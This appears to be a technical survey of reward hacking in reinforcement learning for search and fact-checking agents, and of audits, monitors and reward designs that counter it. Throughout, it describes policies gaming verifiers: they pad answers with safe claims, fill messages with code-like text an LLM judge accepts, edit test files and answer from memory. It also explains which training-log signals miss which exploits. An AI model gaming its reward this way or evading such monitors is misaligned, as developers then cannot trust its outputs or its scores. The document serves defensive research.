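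Even so, the sign of the average gap matters less than whether the policy can easily do more of whatever earns the excess credit, such as citing extra features. Subtracting 0.1 from every recall-only score would make that verifier pessimistic, but the constant would cancel out under GRPO.

Padding an explanation with features works much like padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims. In both cases the addition is safe, and the score does not penalize irrelevance. The main difference is that an explanation can cite at most ten features, while an answer can include as much filler as its length allows.

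Tracking explanation length would have missed the padding in these runs, because the padded explanations were no longer than before. In one run, the average explanation went from citing 5.1 features in 68 words to citing 8.6 in 58 words. An overall score can also hide padding. On five real access-control policies, the padding model had the highest F1, at 0.779, although all the models' margins of error overlapped. It cited nearly every feature, so its recall was 0.965 but its precision was among the lowest.

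### Building an audit for a fact-checker

No program can compute the true grounding of an answer, but a developer can write pairs of answers whose order is clear. The audit starts from real questions with saved passages and a good answer to each, which a person has confirmed. The developer then makes versions that differ from the original in one respect:

- **Padding.** Add claims that the passages support but the question doesn't need.
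- **Relevance.** Replace the relevant claims with the same number of supported claims about something else.
- **Missing evidence.** Keep the answer but delete the passage that supports one of its claims.
- **Swapped passage.** Keep the answer but replace a passage with a similar one about another person, or with a copy that states a different fact.

The medical agent's failures suggest adding two more versions, one that omits a necessary claim and one in another language. The developer should score every version with the complete reward, because much of the medical agent's reward came from the length term rather than the checker.

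One example question asks about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace. The original answer makes two claims, that she was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw lies on the Vistula. The padded version adds two supported claims about her prizes, and the incomplete version leaves out her birthplace. In the last version, a passage about Pierre Curie replaces the one about her birthplace. The designer grades each version. The next two columns show scores from an accurate checker, and the final column shows scores from a checker that passes the Warsaw claim from memory.

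| Version | Designer's grade | $F/(T+1)$ | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$, checker uses memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Padded | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Incomplete | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Swapped passage | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Selection error | | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The four versions form six pairs. With an accurate checker, the smoothed average $F/(T+1)$ misorders one pair by scoring the padded version above the original, so its selection error is 1/6. The plain average $F/T$ misorders no pairs but ties three, and each tie counts as half an error, for a total of 1.5 errors out of six. With the checker that uses memory, the smoothed average also ties the original with the swapped passage and scores the swapped passage above the incomplete version, which raises its total to 2.5 errors out of six.

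The plain average has a higher selection error than the smoothed average, but only the smoothed average directly rewards the policy for padding. The signed gap is no better a guide, because the smoothed average with an accurate checker is 0.075 below the designer's grades on average and still rewards padding. The total also depends on how many versions of each kind of change the developer happens to write. It is therefore better to report the error separately for each kind, along with how much the change raises or lowers the score.

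Separate results for each kind of pair also show what needs fixing. The formula is at fault if padding raises the score even though every verdict is correct, and the checker is at fault if swapping a passage leaves the score unchanged. Even if the reward orders all 60 pairs of one kind correctly, its true error rate on that kind could still be as high as about 5%.

### Exploits missing from the list

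*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one verifier that passed an audit of this kind and another that a policy exploited. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action, requiring exact matches for items such as email addresses and using a language model to judge free text.

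One study tested a verifier by altering the reference actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, then checking whether the verdict changed. Such tests catch only behavior someone has anticipated, and the altered actions may not resemble what an agent would do, so the study also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 real attempts. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were right. A language model judging whole attempts by itself agreed with 72% of the labels, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were right.

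When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the verifier judges only the final message. The agent filled this message with increasingly complicated, code-like text with no answer in it, and the language model accepted it. They fixed this by adding the same check on the message's style for every task, and saw no further exploitation in later runs. The 450 labelled attempts came from models that had not trained against the verifier, so high accuracy on them is little evidence of how well the verifier would hold up as a reward.

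Software can find some exploits that a developer wouldn't think of. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated altered answers to mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks and looked for those that a lenient verifier accepted and a strict one rejected. On mathematics, one round of further alterations raised the share of answers that exposed such a disagreement from 51% to 100%. The lenient verifiers had deliberate bugs, so real verifiers may be much harder to break.

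The audit needs answers that the checker should accept as well as ones it should reject, because a low rate of wrong acceptances can mislead. Ray reports that one existing tool accepted none of 80 faulty outputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Meditron, which labelled nearly every medical claim as neutral, would look just as safe in an audit that counted only wrong acceptances.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model and another to recognize those exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A less demanding option for a fact-checker is to do a short pilot run, have someone read the highest-scoring answers, and add any new exploits to the audit.

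### Warning signs in the training log

Training logs alone can't show that a policy is exploiting its checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for a log containing every prompt, answer, verdict and update. The log depends on which answers the checker accepted, not on which were correct. A run in which every accepted answer is right could therefore produce the same log as one in which some are wrong, so any alarm based only on the log would go off equally often in both.

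Logs are still useful because developers can compare them with expectations that the checker's verdicts don't reflect. For example, an English question calls for an English answer, and an agent can't ground an answer in passages it never retrieved. Each signal below depends on an expectation like these.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each verdict | Signal collapse, or a checker that passes nearly everything | Wrong verdicts in normal proportions |
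| Claims per answer | Padding, and answers that say less | Relevant claims replaced by safe ones |
| Answer length | Very short answers, long gibberish | Padding that adds claims but few words |
| Searches per question | Answering from memory | Searches whose results the agent ignores |
| Language | Answers in the wrong language | Every exploit in the right language |
| Agreement with an independent judge | Wrong verdicts that the judge doesn't share | Mistakes that both make |

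In the medical run without countermeasures, answers started getting shorter about 50 steps before the agent started searching less, so a developer monitoring answer length could have stopped the run early. This order comes from a single run, so it doesn't justify monitoring length alone.

Ji and colleagues also measured the share of answers with no contradicted claims, which was between 96% and 99% for all four agents. Monitoring this share would not have revealed Meditron's collapse or the shortcuts under GPT-4o-mini, because neutral verdicts and missing claims both count as success. Tracking supported, neutral and contradicted claims separately would have exposed Meditron's problem in the first few steps. Recording how often all the rewards in a group are equal would also help.

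Averages can hide a change that affects only some questions. The agent trained against the classifier kept searching throughout training, yet never searched on MEDIQA. Ji and colleagues found that their medical agents answered 98% of the questions in HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset, without searching. A developer should therefore break the figures down by type of question and include some questions unlike those in training.

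An agent that searches only to confirm what it already believes can keep its number of searches and claims, answer length and language constant while its answers rely less and less on what it finds. Steady metrics therefore don't rule out exploitation, and detecting this kind requires a person or a model to read the answers.

### Adding a second judge

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure from rubric grading. Every 20 steps, the policy answers questions unlike those in training, and both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the answers. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. A growing gap is the warning sign, because if one judge were simply five points stricter, the gap would be there from the start and stay the same.

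The developer should save the queries, passages and verdicts so that another judge can grade the same rollouts later. A small change in average score between checkpoints is weak evidence of a real difference. If scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 300 answers has a standard error of 0.017, and two such averages can differ by about 0.05 by chance. Using the same questions at each checkpoint usually narrows this range.

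The second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the checker. In the earlier hypothetical, the policy's switch to vague sentences slightly raised the checker's support rate while real support fell from 70% to 20%. If a second judge accepted 90% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones in either style, its support rate would fall from 66% to 26%. If it had the same error rates as the checker, its support rate would show the same small rise, and the gap between the two scores would stay at zero. The developer would then probably trust the result more than before because the scores agree.

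Judges can share a weakness for several reasons, and using a different model removes only some of them. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three models matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other, but it used the training judge's rubric and so couldn't detect faults in that rubric. Likewise, a second fact-checker that receives the same list of extracted claims can't detect that the answer merges two people called Dick Hanley. A fact-checker that receives only the agent's passages can't detect that the agent avoided a source that disagreed.

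An independent judge should read the question and the whole answer, and run some searches of its own. It should also assess something the checker doesn't, such as which of two answers is more useful. A relevance filter can estimate how much of the support rate comes from filler, although such filters also remove some relevant claims. If the documents are fixed, another test is to count the answers that score above the honest ceiling. People should still read a sample of answers, chosen partly at random and partly from those on which the checker and the judge disagree most.

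A strong judge may be too expensive to use on every answer. One good place to use it is on criteria that the checker has newly credited since the last checkpoint. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests starting with groups in which few attempts pass. If one attempt in eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, but if seven pass, each gets only 0.38, so a wrong pass does the most damage in a group that mostly fails. On programming tasks, checking these groups first and penalizing the exploits found brought exploitation close to zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order used about twice as many labels and left 36–52% of attempts exploiting the tests. A fact-checker gives fractional scores, so the nearest equivalent would be a group with one score far above the rest.

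Developers can also test their monitoring by planting a known bias in a checker and seeing whether the monitoring detects it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a setup for doing this with rubric judges, along with an automatic detector that reads the training rollouts.

### Investigating a finished rollout

A detailed investigation of a suspicious rollout can settle more than another score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among language models in six roles. One lists the claims behind a result, and another works out what each claim requires. This second model sees the task but not the agent's answer when it decides what the final result must satisfy. Others challenge these requirements, propose tests, run them and review the evidence. A fixed program then combines the findings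 into a verdict, which can be "unverified", and saves the evidence so that a person can repeat the tests.

Ordinary fact-checkers don't penalize omissions. Listing what a question requires without seeing the answer would help catch them. The Curie question requires both her birthplace and its river, so an answer stating only that Warsaw lies on the Vistula would fail because it doesn't say she was born there.

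Sun and colleagues tested their system on five recorded attempts at each of 89 computing tasks. In 36 tasks, some attempts had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first in 30 of these, compared with 24 when the same model scored the transcripts directly. Ties may explain part of this lead. A task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first had passed, and a system with only five possible verdicts produces more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

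The system also caught a faulty program that had earned full reward. The task was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, with its eigenvector, faster than a standard library. The benchmark checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 inputs, the system found that the program gave a wrong answer for a two-by-two matrix with some extremely large entries. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the example doesn't show that training had taught the agent to exploit the tests. It is better evidence that the system can find mistakes that the reward doesn't catch.

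Some of the investigator's mistakes would also occur with search agents. In two tasks, it approved a failing attempt because it had tested the result against files the agent had produced. In another, it checked an agent's ranking of documents against the agent's own record of that ranking, which was wrong. A stronger model corrected the ranking error but still wrongly approved one of the two failing attempts. A fact-checking version would make the same kind of mistake if it trusted the passages the agent had retrieved. The agent that searched for "Marie Curie born 1876" would pass unless the investigator ran its own search for her date of birth.

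Failures are also easier to confirm in computing tasks, because running a program on a bad input proves that it fails. For a claim about a person's life, the investigator can often only find a more reliable source. Each investigation took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes for the original attempt. That is too slow to grade every rollout during training, but reasonable for a few dozen at each checkpoint, chosen from those that the checker scored highest and the second judge scored lowest.

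## How can the reward be designed so that exploitation does not pay?

Even after an investigator exposes a bad rollout, training will keep producing others like it as long as they score above the group average. The remedies below change the reward so that such rollouts no longer score above average. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from models that don't search.

### Adding the checker's score or multiplying by it

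Let $C$ be 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the checker's score, from 0 to 1. A designer can add $C$ and $S$ to get the reward, or multiply them. The table compares four replies to the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace. The third reply confuses Marie with Pierre Curie and answers "the Seine", citing passages that support "Curie was born in Paris" and "Paris lies on the Seine".

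| Reply | $C$ | $S$ | $C+S$ | $C+0.3S$ | $C(0.7+0.3S)$ | $C\times S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, unsupported | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong, supported | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, unsupported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If correctness and support have equal weight, a wrong answer with full support scores as high as a right answer with none. A smaller weight on support ranks the right answer higher, but GRPO can undo the benefit. Suppose the weight is 0.3 and all eight attempts at a question are wrong, but three have full support and the other five have none. The three receive a reward of 0.3 and an advantage of +1.29, while the others get −0.77. A weight of 0.003 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On questions the policy never gets right, it therefore learns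 only to seek support, and a smaller weight doesn't weaken this training. Even if one of the five unsupported attempts is right, the three wrong attempts with full support still get +0.20.

The last two columns "gate" the checker's score, so support adds to the reward only when the answer is right. A group with no right answer then produces no update. The two gated formulas differ on a right answer without evidence, which receives 0.7 under $C(0.7+0.3S)$ and 0 under $C\times S$. In the second example, the first formula gives the three wrong attempts −0.38, while the second gives all eight attempts a reward of 0 and produces no update. *StructReward* (2026), on reasoning about images, takes a position in between. A right answer receives 0.35 if none of its steps match the reference and up to 1.21 if they all do, while a wrong answer receives at most 0.10, for its format. A gate works only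 if wrong answers receive almost no reward, and the medical agent's reward did not meet this condition because it rewarded length.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested gating on web search agents. A language model splits each training question into statements with blanks. For the Curie question, these would be "Marie Curie was born in X" and "Y flows through X". A statement counts only if the final response fills in its blanks, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements link it to the answer. The evidence score is the share of statements that count, scaled so that the best attempt in the group gets 1. This score makes up 30% of the reward for a right answer.

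The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent on four benchmarks, with twice the context length used in training.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 30.3% |
| Right answer only | 28.7% |
| Evidence score added for right answers | 36.6% |
| The same, without the link requirement | 31.9% |
| Evidence score added for all answers | 27.1% |

Rewarding evidence on every answer, including wrong ones, removed the whole gain. Dropping the requirement that evidence be linked to the answer lowered accuracy by almost five points, because the agent learned to find things that fitted one clue but had nothing to do with its answer. Under the gated reward, the number of searches dipped early and then kept rising, whereas the agent rewarded only for right answers made fewer. These results come from single runs, and the weight given to evidence matters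 a good deal, since accuracy was only 30.8% when evidence made up 10% of the reward. Credit for wrong answers isn't always harmful. An earlier method that rewards wrong attempts for the hidden names they uncover reached 30.5%.

*OpenReward* (2025) trained a reward model that uses search tools to judge long answers. The model searched too much when tool use earned a reward regardless of the verdict, and too little when only the verdict counted. *OpenReward* therefore rewarded tool use only when the verdict was correct.

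Whether a reward adds or multiplies its component scores seems to matter most where cheating is easy. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it returns a solution file and a test file. The grader runs the returned test, so the model can pass by editing it. A second network scored how much the output resembled the example solutions. Adding this score to the test score still rewarded the model for passing edited tests, whereas multiplying the two pushed the reward towards zero once the second network recognized the edits. On a bug-fixing task, where cheating was harder, adding or multiplying made little difference.

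With gating, the policy learns nothing from questions it never gets right. Gating also requires a reference answer, which open questions don't have. And it still allows every claim-level exploit when the answer is right, so a correct reply about the Vistula could still gain reward from padding if $S$ is the smoothed average.

### Rewarding coverage of the sources

The support rate divides by the number of claims that the policy chose to make. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes RioRAG, which uses a checklist instead. For each training question, the software retrieves web pages, extracts short facts called nuggets from each one, and merges them into a checklist without duplicates. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, so the policy doesn't control the denominator. The policy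 writes from the retrieved pages but does not choose the searches.

Suppose the checklist has ten items. A reply with three claims, all supported and all on the list, has a support rate of 1.00 but covers only 0.30 of the list. A reply with twelve claims, ten supported and eight on the list, has a support rate of 0.83 and a coverage of 0.80. Rewarding coverage favors the fuller answer but does not penalize its two unsupported claims, so a policy could raise its reward by writing down everything that might be on the list.

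RioRAG discourages this by shrinking the reward for long answers. Beyond a free length $l_0$, an answer of length $l$ with coverage $s$ earns

$$r=s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right],$$

where $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ set how fast the reward decays. As an illustration, take $k=m=1$ and $\tau=300$ words, and an answer at the free limit that covers six of ten items. Another 20-word sentence costs about 6% of the reward, so it pays only if it has more than a 41% chance of covering a new item. Filler covers no item and never pays beyond the limit. Below the limit, filler and false claims are both free.

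On LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, RioRAG recalled 72.8% of the reference facts, compared with 63.2% for the best rival method. It also had the lowest hallucination rate on a second benchmark, at 20.9%, so the lack of a penalty for false claims seems to have done little harm. Without the length term, recall on LongFact fell to 56.2% and the answers became much less dense. Wang, Ren and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they also report that the reward hardly changed as the answers grew, so it is more likely that nothing in the reward stopped the answers from getting longer. It is unclear why longer answers would contain fewer of the reference facts.

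Computing the reward took 2.32 seconds per training sample when done one step at a time, about twice as long as getting a score from a single model. It took 0.72 seconds when run alongside training.

If the checklist came from passages the search agent retrieved, the agent could exploit coverage in a new way, by retrieving one page with little information and covering everything on it. To prevent this, the designer would have to build the checklist from separate searches. Even then, a page that wrongly gives Curie's birth year as 1876 could put that error on the checklist.

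### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes partial credit. The policy writes from memory, and a 32-billion-parameter model then compares the whole answer with web documents saved in advance. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

If claim $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of contradicting the documents, and the chances are independent, the expected reward is

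$$\prod_i (1-q_i).$$

Each additional claim multiplies this by a number no greater than 1, so adding claims can't raise it. Safe filler always increases the reward under $F/(T+1)$, but has no effect on it here.

The same formula also rewards answers that make fewer claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with 10 claims earns 0.82 on average and one with 30 claims earns 0.55. An answer with no claims, such as "I don't know", earns 1. Only the KL penalty keeps answers from becoming too short. In one test with a penalty weight of 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so a designer probably has to find a safe weight for each model. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

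With these safeguards the results were good. The evaluation used different models from the one that supplied the reward.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Trained on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Trained on the binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The policy made fewer claims, and most of the ones it dropped were wrong. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

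Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested rewards between the two extremes. When the reward was the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the policy padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. When the same checker rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checker's preference for certain styles. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to VeriScore made the reward binary, but the policy could still exploit VeriScore's sensitivity to style. The protection therefore seems to come from both judging the whole answer and using a binary verdict.

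In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found almost no difference between the two rewards. They trained four models with each reward and scored them with VeriScore's $F_1@K$ on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

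The choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. With $K=20$, the claim counts from the original biographies would raise $F_1@K$ from about 0.35 to 0.51, but Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score on biographies only went from 39.9 to 40.1. Their binary run probably changed the policy much less than the original one did. They also had less reason to tune the binary reward, because they were comparing these rewards with their own method, which outperformed them on all four models. The evidence that the binary reward works better than VeriScore therefore comes mainly from the original paper.

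The binary reward discourages false claims, but it doesn't reward a search agent for grounding its answers. A claim passes if no document contradicts it, even if no document mentions it. The rollout that answered the Curie question without searching would therefore earn 1, the same as the well-grounded one, and an invented detail about an obscure person would usually pass too. If the checker read only the passages the agent had retrieved, the safest policy would be to retrieve nothing.

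### A critic that looks for the weakest claim

A checker that stays the same gives the policy time to find its mistakes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, instead train a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. The policy writes a biography, the critic names one fact that it thinks is wrong, and an outside validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is right, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. The policy $\pi$ and the critic $\kappa$ are therefore playing

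$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(c)],$$

where $c$ is the fact that the critic picks and $R(c)$ is 1 if it is right.

A perfect critic finds an error whenever there is one, so the policy gets a reward of 1 only if every fact is right. This is close to the target of the binary reward, but the validator has to check only one fact. If the critic picks facts at random, the expected reward is $F/T$, the support rate. The protection therefore depends on the critic's skill. With a weak critic, the policy can again raise its expected reward by padding its answer, because one false claim is harder to find among twelve than among three.

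On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised FActScore from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checks every fact reached 0.867 but used 439,000 validator calls, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. These counts exclude the compute used to train and run the critic, which starts from the same model as the policy. FActScore also dipped slightly at first, while the critic was still learning.

Wu and colleagues tested what the critic and the validator contribute, using Qwen3-4B:

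| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Critic never updated | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The policy trained against the fixed critic had the highest FActScore, partly because it stated fewer facts. The policy trained against the adapting critic stated 3.8 more correct facts per biography and 1.1 more wrong ones. That is better for most readers, but not for those who care only about errors. The instruction to write eight sentences limited how much any policy could shorten its answers.

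A critic adds a risk because it also earns a reward when the checker rejects a true claim. Training then searches for these errors as well as for false claims that the checker accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports this problem in mathematics, where a generator and a critic argued before a weaker judge. Debate closed 45% of the performance gap and prevented the rapid hacking seen without a critic, but the critic tended to learn to fool the judge unless the researchers constrained the players. If a fact-checker often rejects fair paraphrases, a critic would push the policy towards copying.

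The second network in the arithmetic puzzles also adapts during training. It learns to tell the model's outputs from example solutions, so any trick the model keeps using becomes a way to identify its outputs. Cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to about 1%. With a KL penalty instead, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every strength tested. This is evidence against relying on a KL penalty to stop exploits, since an exploit such as an edited test file can consist mostly of ordinary text. The second network needs examples of good behavior, although 10% of those used here contained cheating. Damani and colleagues also found that when the network read full stories in another task, it judged them largely by length.

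### Preparing the checks in advance

Searching for evidence during training is slow, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the searching before the policy is trained. This policy also writes from memory. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the original model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They turned the supported claims into a checklist for that question, and used both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

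The reward combines three main scores. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share of the items it addresses that are correct. Truth is the small model's average score over all the answer's claims. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. The researchers varied the three main weights when training Qwen2.5-14B. The recall and precision columns below come from a separate benchmark, and the win rate is against the untrained model on another benchmark.

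| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 65.5% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 15.3% |

The model trained only for truth had the best FActScore and the worst answers, a common result of rewarding precision. Training on the checklist alone encouraged the model to cover more than it could reliably get right. Combining the two rewards reduced both problems, but the weights still had to trade one against the other, and the preferred setting gave up 16 points of win rate to gain 12 points of FActScore.

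Preparation took 20 hours, and several training runs can reuse the results. The factual reward then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

This design is a poor fit for a search agent. The checklist contains only facts the original model could already produce, so an agent that found a new fact would get no recall credit for it. The truth model isn't shown any passages, so an agent could pass its check by answering from memory. The truth model also stays fixed while the agent trains, which gives the agent time to find claims that the truth model misjudges. A designer could keep the efficiency by preparing checklists in advance from independent searches, as long as the facts don't change before training ends.

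### Spending a few reliable checks

All these designs rely on a checker that makes mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* examines what it would take to correct these mistakes during training. It assumes that the checker accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones, called accepted errors. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a right answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives an accepted error.

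The same paper proves that a developer cannot tell from the training log whether any accepted answers are wrong. Even if the developer knows that some are, no method that uses only the log is guaranteed to identify which ones. For any accepted answer, some possible truth that fits the log would make the method wrong at least half the time. The paper also proves that no adjustment based only on the log is guaranteed to lower $p_H$ without lowering $p_G$. The log would look the same if the right answers and the accepted errors swapped places, so an update that reduces errors in one case reduces right answers in the other. This limit also applies to KL penalties, which may still help in practice but are not guaranteed to.

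Audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really right, remove this ambiguity. Let $g$ be the direction in which ordinary training changes the policy. The paper adds a correction

$$u=-\lambda P\,\nabla p_H,$$

which pushes against the errors found in audits. $P$ removes any part of the push that lies along $g$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because of $P$, the correction doesn't change how fast total acceptance $p_G+p_H$ is rising at that moment, so whatever it takes from errors goes to right answers. The theorem states that errors decline and right answers increase whenever

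$$\lambda\,\lVert P\,\nabla p_H\rVert^2>\nabla p_H\cdot g,$$

that is, whenever the correction is stronger than the reward's own push towards errors. This requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy still makes.

If the correction also keeps a minimum strength $\kappa$ and the push towards errors never exceeds $D$, the share $q$ of accepted answers that are wrong satisfies

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right).$$

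The errors present at the start fade away, and a stronger correction lowers the level that remains.

In the experiment, a model with half a billion parameters replaced digits in a sequence by given rules, and the checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits but wrong earlier, so copying it passed the check. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

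Partial auditing worked well in the experiment even though the theorem assumes full coverage, probably because every error used the same trick. A search agent can go wrong in many ways, and audits that catch irrelevant claims may do nothing about merged biographies. The experiment's audits were also perfect, whereas people often disagree about whether a claim has support. Fact-checkers also reject many supported claims, which breaks the assumption that right answers always pass, so total correctness could fall even as accepted errors decline. Still, audits are the only remedy here that adds new information about the checker's mistakes, and even a few dozen careful investigations per checkpoint could supply some.

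### Patching shortcuts or changing what is scored

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, describes an agent that earned separate points for good behavior and for right answers. By step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. According to the account, changing the reward weights only "relocates the hack", because the agent can still collect points for behavior without a right answer. The medical agent's bonus for searching had the same fault, and the agent collected it while its answers got shorter.

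Another option is to fade out the process reward during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents whose process reward kept rising after update 30 while their results got worse. Reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this decline, but the agents then scored 0.568, hardly better than the 0.559 they scored with outcome reward alone. Fading out a fact-checker's reward would also remove the search agent's only incentive to use evidence.

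Changing what is scored can prevent several shortcuts at once. For questions with known answers, a designer could multiply three terms: whether the answer is right, the share of required points that the cited passages support, and whether every claim is consistent with independent evidence. For the Curie question, the required points are her birthplace and the river that flows through it.

| Reply | Right answer | Required points | No contradiction | Reward |
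|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supported claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, padded with true claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birthplace left out | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No search | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Birth year of 1876 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The Seine" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Padding an answer does not raise the reward, and leaving out a required point loses half of it. The design is harsh, since swapping two digits is penalized as heavily as not searching at all, and most groups might earn nothing early in training. An agent could still answer from memory and find the citations afterward. Nobody has trained a search agent on this combination.

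Patches remain useful for narrow faults with a known fix. For example, the instruction to respond in English stopped the medical agent from writing in Chinese and added no new source of reward.
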